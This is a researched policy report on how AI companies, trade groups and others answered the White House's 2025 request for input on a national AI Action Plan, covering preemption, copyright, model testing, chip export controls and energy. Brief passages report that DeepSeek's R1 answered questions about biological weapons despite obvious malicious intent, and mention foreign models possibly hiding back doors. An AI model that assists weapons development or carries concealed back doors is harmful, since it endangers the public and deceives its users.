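# Industry submissions to the 2025 US AI Action Plan request for information

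## What did the White House ask for, and who answered?

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science, asked the public what a national plan for artificial intelligence should contain. More than 10,000 people and organisations answered. They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, as well as chipmakers, cloud providers, venture capital firms and the trade associations that lobby for them. Each respondent had up to 15 pages and knew that the government might publish the text. The White House released the resulting document, America's AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. People have disagreed since then about how much the companies' requests shaped it.

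### The order and the request

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, number 14110 of October 2023. Biden's order had, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed a second order, number 14179. Its text in the Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to Biden's order as already revoked, though some accounts treat Trump's two orders as one. The second order required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". It gave three officials (the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser)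 180 days to submit an action plan.

NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, issued the request for information on OSTP's behalf on 6 February. The Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025) says the plan would set out how to sustain that dominance and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". It also blames Biden's order for imposing such requirements, so respondents knew that the officials reading their replies favored fewer of them.

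The request's framing showed in the replies. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told OSTP that it shared the administration's objective and repeated the phrase "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". People with quite different worries adapted too. *Request for information for a new US AI Action Plan OSTP RFI* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, encouraged readers to comment even though the administration might not be receptive to talk of safety. It advised them to present safety as a way of keeping the country ahead.

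OSTP suggested about twenty topics, from chips and data centres to procurement and export controls. The list included "intellectual property" and "regulation and governance" but didn't name copyright or state law. Companies raised both, so their submissions often refer to preemption and fair use. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, so that a company faces one national rule instead of many state ones. Fair use is the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some uses of a work without the owner's permission. Judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and how the use affects the market for the original. Companies also wrote a good deal about frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time.

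### What the government owed the people who answered

An agency uses a request for information to collect views, often before it has proposed anything. When it proposes a rule, by contrast, it publishes a draft of a binding regulation and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to consider those comments before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). It must also respond to the significant ones, and a court can throw out the rule if it doesn't. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which proposes using AI to sort such comments, treats them as a guide to the "public concerns that agencies must address".

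Agencies that must respond to comments do not have to agree with them. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change.

OSTP's notice told respondents that replying was voluntary and that the office would take comments "into consideration". Trump's order created no right that anyone could enforce against the government, so an artist or a company whose ideas were ignored had no grounds to sue. The plan itself would not bind anyone directly either, because it is an advisory document without the force of law, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out in *AI in every home*, its analysis of the finished text.

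The notice required every respondent to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the submission's contents "without attribution". OSTP could therefore take a proposal, or a whole sentence, from a company's submission without crediting the company.

### Two totals

Comments closed at 11:59 p.m. on 15 March, 37 days after the request appeared. The White House later described the period as seven weeks, which is correct only if counted from the executive order. Within a week of the deadline, the law firm Mintz published *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), and the trade news site PYMNTS gave the same total in *AI Regulations*. But when the White House announced on 24 April that it had published the comments, it put the total at over 10,000, and the official page lists 10,068.

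The smaller figure probably came from the Federal Register's online counter. In *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, IAPP reported that the site showed more than 8,700 comments on 18 March, none of them yet open to view. The counter would have missed replies sent by email or post, which would account for the 1,300 or so extra, though neither the White House nor NITRD reconciled the two totals when they released the responses. The 10,068 total excludes duplicates and submissions that did not address the request, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* page.

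Either way it was a lot. Tran and colleagues, collecting comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, ended up with 13,698 in all.

### Who wrote the comments

The names in the news were varied. Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan* named Paul McCartney, New York governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in its opening line, then mentioned newspaper publishers, university associations and state governments. Most respondents, however, were private individuals.

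The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from every submission into a searchable database. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (IFP, 2025) counted 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 93% of the total. Around 40% of those were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, although the notice had asked for names. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. A separate analysis by IAPP counted about 755 submissions from organisations, which matches the number left after subtracting IFP's count of individual submissions from the total.

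The database holds 4,784 recommendations. Infrastructure, which covers power supply, chip factories, data centres and permits, accounts for 1,129 of them, compared with 194 for export controls and 156 for open-source AI. Frontier model developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's dealings with other countries. IFP found that they tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Among recommendations that named a part of government that should act, the Department of Commerce came up most often, in around 12%. Commerce contains the office that runs chip export controls and the AI Safety Institute, which tested AI models.

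The best-known academic study of the responses sorted them differently. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, gave each comment to a large language model with a long prompt. The model had to name the submitter, assign a group, choose two "worldviews" from a list of six (accelerationist, safety advocate and so on), and discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of the discards read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" After some corrections by hand, the result looked like this:

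| Group | Responses | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | Sixteen companies named in the prompt, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft |
| Small Tech | 249 | All other technology companies, and venture capital firms |
| Civil society | 9,318 | Individuals, nonprofits, academics, governments, trade associations, large companies outside technology |
| Discarded | 485 | Comments without meaningful policy input |

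The table's count of 265 businesses is clearly too low, and the more than 9,000 submissions labelled "civil society" did not all come from members of the public. That label is mostly a catch-all, and it covers JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and Johnson & Johnson. It also covers the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, because the prompt put every trade association there regardless of the industry it represented. AI Progress, as a nonprofit, belongs there under the same rule, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each count once as Big Tech and again through their coalition. If the Harvard team and IAPP separated people from organisations in the same way, up to 490 of the 9,318 civil society submissions came from organisations. The study does not break down how many of those spoke for business.

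The researchers wrote the list of companies into the prompt, so the 16 isn't a finding either. The list omits Apple and Nvidia, although the paper's definition of Big Tech includes them, and a submission from either would have counted as Small Tech.

To check the sorting, Carvão and colleagues compared the output of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of institution and about 85% of the time on worldview. The researchers then refined the prompt and ran the full set on Gemini, which was cheaper. The 99% is weak evidence of accuracy because civil society makes up 97% of the comments they kept, so a program that gave every comment that label would have scored nearly as well. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, and the paper reports no accuracy score against comments labelled by people. For worldview, the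 prompt classed a comment as "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. The government had just asked everyone how to sustain American dominance, so some comments must have received the label because they echoed the request.

The more useful part of the study is a close reading of 45 submissions, 31 of them from technology companies, investors and industry associations. Its main finding is that the companies agreed on American leadership and light regulation but differed in their other priorities. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon pressed for speed. Older suppliers to business, such as IBM and Microsoft, also wanted few binding rules, but they argued that customers would not adopt AI they did not trust, and so wrote more about documentation and voluntary standards. Anthropic was the exception in asking for mandatory tests of models for national security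 dangers. Venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly; True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company studies a system's likely effects on people, a "gut punch to startups". Smaller technology companies focused on issues related to their products. The security firm CrowdStrike wrote about attackers, and the network company Cloudflare defended open-source models.

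This is believable as a sketch of the industry, but the labels are inconsistent. Google appears among the responsible-AI advocates in one passage and among the accelerationists in another.

### What individuals wrote, and whether anyone organised them

Most individuals wrote about copyright (around 95%, by IFP's estimate), and many of them were worried about artists. IFP judged over 90% of individual submissions to be extremely short, negative and without substance. The Harvard team applied a much looser standard and excluded fewer than 5% of all responses, so its findings about civil society rest largely on comments that IFP considered to have no policy content. IFP's judgment seems a little harsh, since "do not let them take my work" is a policy preference, even if a brief one.

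Some submissions were detailed and specific. Szymczak (2025), an illustrator with a small design business, objected in *Comment on FR Doc # 2025-02305* to what OpenAI and Google had just asked for on copyright. He wanted consent from creators, a market in licences and disclosure of training data, though he also found AI systems "incredibly useful for many things". Another *Comment on FR Doc # 2025-02305* (2025), submitted anonymously, is only a single sentence long and calls AI a "dangerous responsibility laundering device".

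Opponents of the OpenAI and Google proposals organised a joint letter and a petition, but neither explains the thousands of separate comments on this subject. More than 400 actors, directors, musicians and others signed the open letter, which PYMNTS reported they filed as a comment. It counts as one submission however many people signed it. A version also circulated on Change.org as a petition, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, but signing a petition does not file a comment with the government. In their coverage, Tech Brew and PYMNTS describe joint letters but do not mention any drive to get artists to write in individually.

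The AI Alliance (2025), an industry and research group, filed a submission that arrived on 14 March and is numbered 1371. Szymczak's arrived on 15 March and is numbered 7591. If the system numbered comments in order of arrival, about 6,000 came in during the last two days, just after the companies' copyright proposals had become public. A call to action could have produced that rush, but so could the deadline combined with anger among many illustrators on social media.

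The published files are not enough to settle this, because NITRD removed duplicates before release and did not say how many. That would have eliminated any identical form letters, but comments that a campaign prompted and people wrote in their own words would have remained, indistinguishable from the rest. The Effective Altruism Forum post shows that people worried about AI safety were also encouraging one another to write. If IFP's estimate is right, they supplied only a small part of the total, because fewer than 500 individuals wrote about anything other than copyright.

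## What did the companies want on state laws and copyright?

OpenAI and Google both dated their submissions 13 March 2025, two days before the deadline. Individuals wrote mostly about copyright, but OpenAI began with state laws and discussed copyright only after a long section on chip exports.

### OpenAI's bargain with the government

In its submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government (Lehane, 2025). The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a reworked AI Safety Institute. Companies would get a single "front door" to the agencies that deal with national security and economic competition.

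A company that joined would share what it had learned about its models' risks and abilities and give officials access "where appropriate". Officials could also set up secure federal sites for testing models. All of this would be "purely voluntary and optional", and OpenAI did not specify any test that a company would have to take.

In return, the company would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection for any information it shared. It would also get "liability protections", including preemption of state regulations "that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024, so OpenAI was in effect asking for protection from later bills like it. As written,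 the deal would let a company avoid a state's safety rules without accepting any federal ones in their place.

OpenAI introduced the partnership as a way to give companies "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in state legislatures. That count includes AI bills of every kind, but few state laws focus on the security of frontier models. OpenAI also complained that state laws might reduce the training data available to American companies, which has little to do with model security.

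Under the proposal, developers that join would be exempt from some state laws. The exemption would be narrow if Congress follows the clause on model security, or broad if it follows the language about relief from state AI bills.

| State law | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans for the largest models, as in SB 1047 | Escapes | Escapes |
| Disclosure of the works used in training | Must comply | Escapes |
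| Bias checks on software that screens job applicants | Must comply | Escapes |
| Protection of people's voices from AI imitation | Must comply | Escapes |
| General laws against fraud or discrimination | Must comply | Must comply |

Tennessee already protects voices under its ELVIS Act, which Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) cited as a sign that states were acting. The act dates from 2024, so it was not among the 781 bills introduced in 2025. But OpenAI referred in a footnote to "existing or prospective" state laws, so it evidently had older ones in mind too. Even if the proposal covered existing laws, only companies that joined would benefit. An employer that used a participating developer's model to screen applicants would still have to obey the state's hiring law unless it joined too.

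The same footnote acknowledges that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House could endorse it in its plan but not enact it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this a "completely incoherent proposal" in *OpenAI #11*. He thought OpenAI had gone halfway towards something radical and then pulled back from trying to implement it. He overstated the request somewhat by reading it as exemption from all liability, since OpenAI never said how far its "liability protections" would go. But he noticed a real mismatch, because a legislator who wanted to help OpenAI could not tell from the submission whether to preempt a handful of laws or several hundred.

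Mowshowitz also relayed a defence of OpenAI by another commentator, John Pressman. Pressman argued that the administration had asked how America could take and keep the lead in AI, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to reply with patriotic language and a request for wide freedom to act. That explains the tone, and perhaps the ambition, but it doesn't make the proposal any clearer.

### What the others wanted

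In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models", without proposing a partnership to join. "Affect" could cover many more laws than OpenAI's "focus on", since a hiring law affects a frontier model whenever the hiring software runs on one. Elsewhere, Google referred more narrowly to state laws on frontier AI *development*. It also wanted a national approach to privacy.

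Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be liable for that step. It argued that developers often cannot see what their customers do with a model, so they should supply documentation but not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". The technology newsletter Platformer, in *America crafts an AI action plan*, took this to mean that Google would not be liable if somebody used a future model to create a pathogen.

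Google's sentence is broad enough for that, but it appears in a section on international policy, as advice on how governments should divide duties for high-risk systems. Google did not ask for a federal immunity law. Its principle about control also weighs against immunity in the pathogen case, because the developer controls the training and safeguards that determine whether a model will help.

Meta warned that differing state rules would raise the cost of compliance and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. Carvão and colleagues list Meta among the companies that wanted a national framework instead.

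The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) separated federal and state roles more clearly. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued that the federal government should lead on AI models while states police harmful conduct within their borders. They wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use AI and not how it is developed, just as the law punishes people who use computers to hurt others but doesn't dictate how to build computers. California could not pass SB 1047 under this plan, but it could punish an employer whose software discriminated. The weakness is that nobody would have to check a dangerous model before its release, because the firm opposed burdensome rules on development from any level of government.

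Other businesses also wanted preemption. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that TechNet, a technology lobbying group, proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. IBM wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, and PYMNTS found that Uber and JPMorgan Chase did too. Those two mainly use AI in their own services, so preemption limited to frontier models would help them little.

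### One national rule or many state ones

A developer typically trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a state with strict rules on training can in effect set them for the whole country. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* warns that if even a handful of states took different approaches, companies might find it hard to offer products across borders and users might turn to foreign ones. Small companies would have the most trouble. Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that some startups have no lawyer on staff. OpenAI added that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

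This is a good argument about rules for building models. It's less convincing for rules on hiring or voice imitation, where a company can change its product or contracts in one state, as businesses already do to comply with employment law. Neither OpenAI nor Google gave an example of a product that a state AI law had delayed. The 781 bills were only proposals, so companies didn't have to comply with them.

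The best argument against preempting state laws is that Congress had nothing to replace them with. Congress had considered 158 bills mentioning AI over two years, according to a Brennan Center count cited by Marketplace, but had not passed a comprehensive law. If Congress preempted state rules without setting its own standard, companies would face no AI-specific rules on the preempted subjects.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on preemption in its submission, *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), although Carvão and colleagues present it as opposing the companies on the issue. EFF mentioned state legislatures once, to observe that they and Congress had begun to grapple with secret automated systems. Its blog post summarising the submission doesn't discuss preemption either.

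EFF wanted careful regulation of systems that help decide who gets a job, housing or medical care. It also warned that aggressive rules for general-purpose tools would favour large companies. It told regulators to focus on how AI tools are used rather than the tools themselves, which is close to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. EFF opposed preemption later, in a letter about attempts to add it to the annual defence bill.

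The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gave the states' side more support. According to Carvão and colleagues, its submission described people who had lost jobs, loans and housing because of AI systems, and called for legally enforceable bias audits. States could require such audits without waiting for Congress.

Other groups defended state laws explicitly in July, around the plan's release. Consumer Reports argued that states must be free to protect consumers while Congress failed to act. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, pointed to state efforts against biased AI in employment, education, health care and policing. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a coalition told Trump that it would not accept any version of a moratorium.

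### What OpenAI asked for on copyright

OpenAI argued that training a model on copyrighted works is fair use. It wrote that its models extract patterns from the works and do not replicate them for the public, so training creates something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". Courts call a use transformative if it has a new purpose or character, and this counts towards fair use.

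The claim about commercial value is the weaker half of the argument. Alexander Doria, quoted by thezvi, objected that OpenAI's newer products compete directly with writers, journalists and Wikipedia editors. A month earlier, a federal court in Delaware had also rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for using Thomson Reuters's legal material to build a rival research tool. But Ross's tool did not generate text, so the ruling did not settle how fair use applies to chatbots.

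OpenAI then turned to national security. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies had no fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". After that, its actual requests are rather mild. It asked the government to:

- shape international talks on copyright, so that other countries do not impose their rules on American AI companies;
- assess how much data American companies can get, and whether other countries are restricting it;
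- open up more data that the government holds or supports;
- monitor policy debates and lawsuits at home, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

None of these requests is for an exemption from copyright law, although Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption to train their AI* and other headlines used that word. OpenAI wanted officials to defend its reading of existing law. It hinted at wanting more when, in a list of China's advantages, it counted the US among democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute", but it never asked Congress for a statute.

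The request to weigh in on lawsuits could still have been very valuable, because the New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft at the time and the government might have sided with OpenAI in court. In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, made a more detailed request of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that the group wanted the Justice and Commerce Departments to oppose large class actions over AI training and argue against heavily compounded damages.

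OpenAI was also represented by AI Progress, a coalition that urged White House officials to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use. The coalition opposed any statutory licence, under which the law would permit training in exchange for royalties, and wanted to stop governments from forcing companies to disclose their datasets. Anthropic is also a member, but its own submission did not mention copyright or state laws.

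### Google's and Meta's versions

Google praised both fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, which let people copy works to analyse them by computer. The European Union has such exceptions in its law, while the US relies on fair use, and Google did not ask Congress to write an exception. It wanted industry to keep its access to "openly available data". Unlike OpenAI, it argued that without these rules developers would face unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with data owners.

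Meta made the most far-reaching copyright request. It wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training AI on public data is fair use, according to Platformer, which had a copy of the company's submission. Such an order could have directed the Justice Department's arguments, but judges interpret the Copyright Act, and publishers could have kept suing. Andreessen Horowitz asked the administration to "clarify" that existing law protects training, but did not say how. Georgetown Law noted that the plan did not mention fair use.

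### Could the companies just buy licences?

Publishers replied that a market for training data already existed. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for more than 2,200 American publishers, pointed to over 100 publicly reported licensing deals, with buyers including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group argued that publishers should not have to subsidise AI any more than cloud companies should have to give away computing power.

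The alliance agreed with OpenAI that copyright law needed no revision, and quoted OpenAI's earlier comments to the Copyright Office in support. But the two disagreed about what the law already allowed, which the alliance wanted the courts to decide. Both also disliked the European system, in which copyright owners can opt out of text and data mining. OpenAI thought opt-outs made the supply of data unpredictable, while the alliance thought they put an impossible burden on owners, who would have to monitor every crawler and AI developer and hope that the developers respected their wishes.

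In the open letter quoted by Platformer, actors and musicians including Ben Stiller, Cynthia Erivo and Mark Ruffalo said they saw no reason to weaken copyright when AI companies could do "what the law requires" and negotiate licences. But the lawsuits were about whether the law does require licences, since developers don't need them if training is fair use.

The 100 deals show that large owners will sell licences, but not that a developer could license everything it uses. In the submission *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, the copyright scholar Sag (2025) argued that licensing is impractical at this scale, since Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Mowshowitz favoured mandatory licensing like that for music on the radio, which would avoid separate negotiations. AI Progress objected that somebody would still have to administer royalties for billions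 of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. That seems a serious problem for a universal scheme, but it doesn't justify failing to pay a newspaper group that has set prices for its work.

Some groups that don't sell AI models also sided with the companies on training. Public Knowledge (2025), a public interest group, asked the government to protect "the rights to read and learn" that make training possible. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit whose members include many academic researchers, defended fair use.

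EFF thought that training probably does not infringe copyright, and that compulsory licensing would entrench the largest companies because newer ones could not afford the fees. It also doubted that artists would see much of the money. EFF wrote that Google reportedly paid one music label more than $400 million in an earlier round of licensing, but that labels often failed to share such payments with musicians. This is a fair warning to illustrators who expect licences to replace lost income, although those who wanted the right to refuse would still gain something.

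### Would America lose to China?

OpenAI's warning is correct only if Chinese developers have all the data they want, American companies would lose access to data without fair use, and that loss would be large enough to decide the race.

OpenAI's evidence that China would let its developers use whatever they could find was mostly the Chinese state's support for important industries. The claim is plausible, but AI Progress wrote that China was still "considering" copyright laws that would leave training unrestricted. Without fair use, American companies would not lose all their data, but they would have to pay for protected works and do without those whose owners refused. Platformer called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if it had to pay.

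OpenAI's account of AI progress makes a sudden defeat look unlikely. Earlier in the submission, Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, including data. By that rule, a company that lost a fifth of its resources would lose only about a third of the intelligence it gains from doubling them (ln(0.8)/ln(2) ≈ −0.32). Mowshowitz made a similar objection without the arithmetic, and also doubted that American labs would honour such restrictions.

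The calculation treats all data as equally useful, which favors the critics too much. Books and journalism are better training material than most of the web, and the News/Media Alliance itself quoted an OpenAI employee, Josh Tobin, who said data quality is probably the biggest factor in how good a model is. Losing those works could therefore hurt models more than their volume suggests, though their quality would also make them worth paying for.

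Sag made a more modest argument about competition, which doesn't depend on China winning. He argued that strict copyright rules would push training abroad. AI Progress named Japan and Singapore as countries that had made their copyright laws friendlier to AI developers, and a company that moved its training there might still pay American authors nothing.

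## What did the companies want on testing, chip exports and energy?

Anthropic filed its ten-page submission on 6 March 2025, a week before OpenAI and Google filed theirs. The company mostly argued that the government should learn more about advanced AI and protect it better, and did not address state laws or copyright.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It used the term for systems that equal or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, operate a computer as a person does, reason through a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. In a blog post about the submission, Anthropic was more definite and said it expected such systems in "late 2026 or early 2027".

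Trump would still be president on either date, so Anthropic wanted preparations to begin at once. It asked the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys of businesses and of how Americans spend their time. It also wanted officials to study how AI might change the tax base.

Other requests were meant to stop foreign governments from stealing models. Export controls keep advanced chips from China, but if China stole a model, it would get what an American company had already used those chips to make. A single theft could therefore undo much of the controls' effect. Anthropic proposed classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and new security standards for the computing clusters that train and run models. It also wanted intelligence agencies to treat foreign AI development as a top priority.

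### Who would test the models

Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which Platformer described as "currently being gutted". Anthropic wanted NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, to work with intelligence and defence officials to design tests for national security dangers, particularly biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also said the government would need its own specialists and classified computers to run the tests.

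Anthropic cited two models as evidence. Its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. R1, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious, though Anthropic said R1 did not yet have dangerous capabilities itself. Testers therefore have to check both whether a model will help an attacker and whether its help would be useful.

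Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It said the government must first be able to gather and weigh that evidence. Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as asking for mandatory tests, without mentioning that the requirement depended on evidence. Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough, so the government could have done everything Anthropic asked for without ever requiring a test.

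OpenAI offered testing only as part of its voluntary partnership. Google wanted Commerce and NIST to create voluntary evaluations, and it opposed foreign rules that would make companies repeat tests before selling a model. It proposed "home government" testing, in which a company would have its model assessed once, with its own government, and other countries would accept the result. That would work only if regulators elsewhere trusted American tests. Google also wanted friendly governments to agree on risk thresholds.

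Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, a newsletter comparison of the three submissions, took them as proof against the popular theory that AI companies talk up the dangers of AI to win regulations only large companies can afford to follow. The government had invited the companies to ask for anything, and none asked for strict rules. This counts only somewhat against the theory, since a company that wanted strict rules would hardly have expected to get them from this administration.

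### The diffusion rule

The submissions on chip exports are mostly about the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a regulation the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office. The US already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. As the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains, officials feared that Chinese institutions were getting around this by renting chips in foreign data centres or setting up shell companies in countries that could still buy them. The rule therefore covered the whole world and divided it into three tiers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many countries between them.

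| Tier | Under the rule | In OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 allies, with essentially no limits | Allies, plus low-risk countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, with a cap on each country's chips | Only countries with a history of letting chips or technology leak to Tier 3 |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and 20 others, which could buy almost no advanced chips | China, countries aligned with it and any under a US arms embargo |

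The cap for a Tier 2 country was equivalent to about 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double its cap through an agreement with the US government. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, according to the Biden White House's fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

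Large American cloud companies could get general permission to build data centres in most countries if they kept at least half of their computing power in the US and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

The chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Opponents argued that countries facing caps would buy from China instead. Biden's officials replied that China did not have enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre abroad with its own chips. This reply was strong in early 2025 but would weaken as Chinese factories improved.

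In March 2025, the companies were still trying to change the AI Diffusion Rule. They never had to comply with most of it, because the Commerce Department began rescinding it on 13 May, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

### Tighter or looser controls

Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and asked the administration to consider restricting the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but it is very good at generating text. Developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, so a chip that generates text quickly can help train an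 advanced model.

Anthropic also wanted to lower the 1,700-chip threshold, though it did not propose a new number. An order of 1,700 chips cost about $40 million. Thirty buyers in one country could each order that many without a licence, bringing in 51,000 chips in total, more than the country's entire cap. Anthropic also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

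OpenAI mainly wanted to sell to more countries. Lehane proposed ending caps on computing power for countries in Tier 1. Those countries already had no caps, so the change would matter only for countries that moved up from Tier 2. The section on Tier 2 recommends further measures "in addition to the steps above", which could mean ending the caps for Tier 2 countries as well.

OpenAI's position on chip exports to China was closer to Anthropic's than most coverage suggested. It wrote that the government "could" extend its controls to chips needed for reinforcement learning and for running models on a large scale. That description fits the H20, although OpenAI did not name it.

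OpenAI also wanted other countries to ban Huawei chips, and it suggested keeping Chinese models that create security risks out of data centres in Tier 1 countries. Mowshowitz saw this as an attempt to ban a competitor, DeepSeek. He pointed out that DeepSeek cannot alter a model that a user has already downloaded, or take data from someone running a private copy. He's right, but a developer could hide a flaw in a model before releasing it. OpenAI also proposed that the government test foreign models for such back doors, which would deal with that risk without a ban.

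Google asked for "balanced" export controls and complained that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It did not say which provisions it would change, but it promised a fuller analysis by May. Like Anthropic, it wanted more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

Meta opposed export controls on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its submission, quoted by Platformer, Meta warned that such controls would take America out of the race and let Chinese companies set the standard. A developer can't post a model on the internet for Americans only, so a strict export control would in practice forbid publishing it. The AI Alliance also opposed these controls. The diffusion rule had exempted open-weight models, but Anthropic was asking for export restrictions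 on "certain model weights" without specifying which. Platformer noted that Meta didn't mention that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

Each position suits the company's business. Anthropic sells access to its models, not chips, so tighter controls would do its business little harm and would slow its Chinese competitors. OpenAI wanted customers everywhere and described the world as a "Total Addressable Market". Google rents out computing power abroad, and Meta gives its models away. But commercial interest can't fully explain the positions, because OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same business and still disagreed about the diffusion rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also publicly praised the rule's approach in January, before OSTP requested comments.

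### Power, permits and government contracts

The three companies agreed much more about electricity. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It wanted a national target of adding 50 gigawatts for AI by that year. Google cited a forecast that demand from AI data centres would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, so Anthropic's target for America alone was higher.

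All three asked for faster permits, above all for transmission lines. Lehane wrote that these lines can take ten years or more to complete. At that pace, a line proposed in March 2025 would open around 2035, so Anthropic's target depended on much quicker approvals or on power stations beside the data centres. Anthropic suggested using federal land for those power stations.

OpenAI made the most far-reaching energy proposals. It called for a law on the scale of the 1956 act that funded the interstate highways, and for special zones where AI projects could skip some environmental reviews. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to prioritise data centres' orders for turbines and transformers.

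OpenAI also asked for public money through tax credits, loans and guarantees. Mowshowitz liked the ideas on permits but called the tax incentives an unnecessary handout, arguing that private companies would build anyway if the government removed the obstacles. OpenAI's own statement that investors had hundreds of billions of dollars ready supports him, although the company argued that newcomers would struggle to raise enough to compete with the largest cloud companies.

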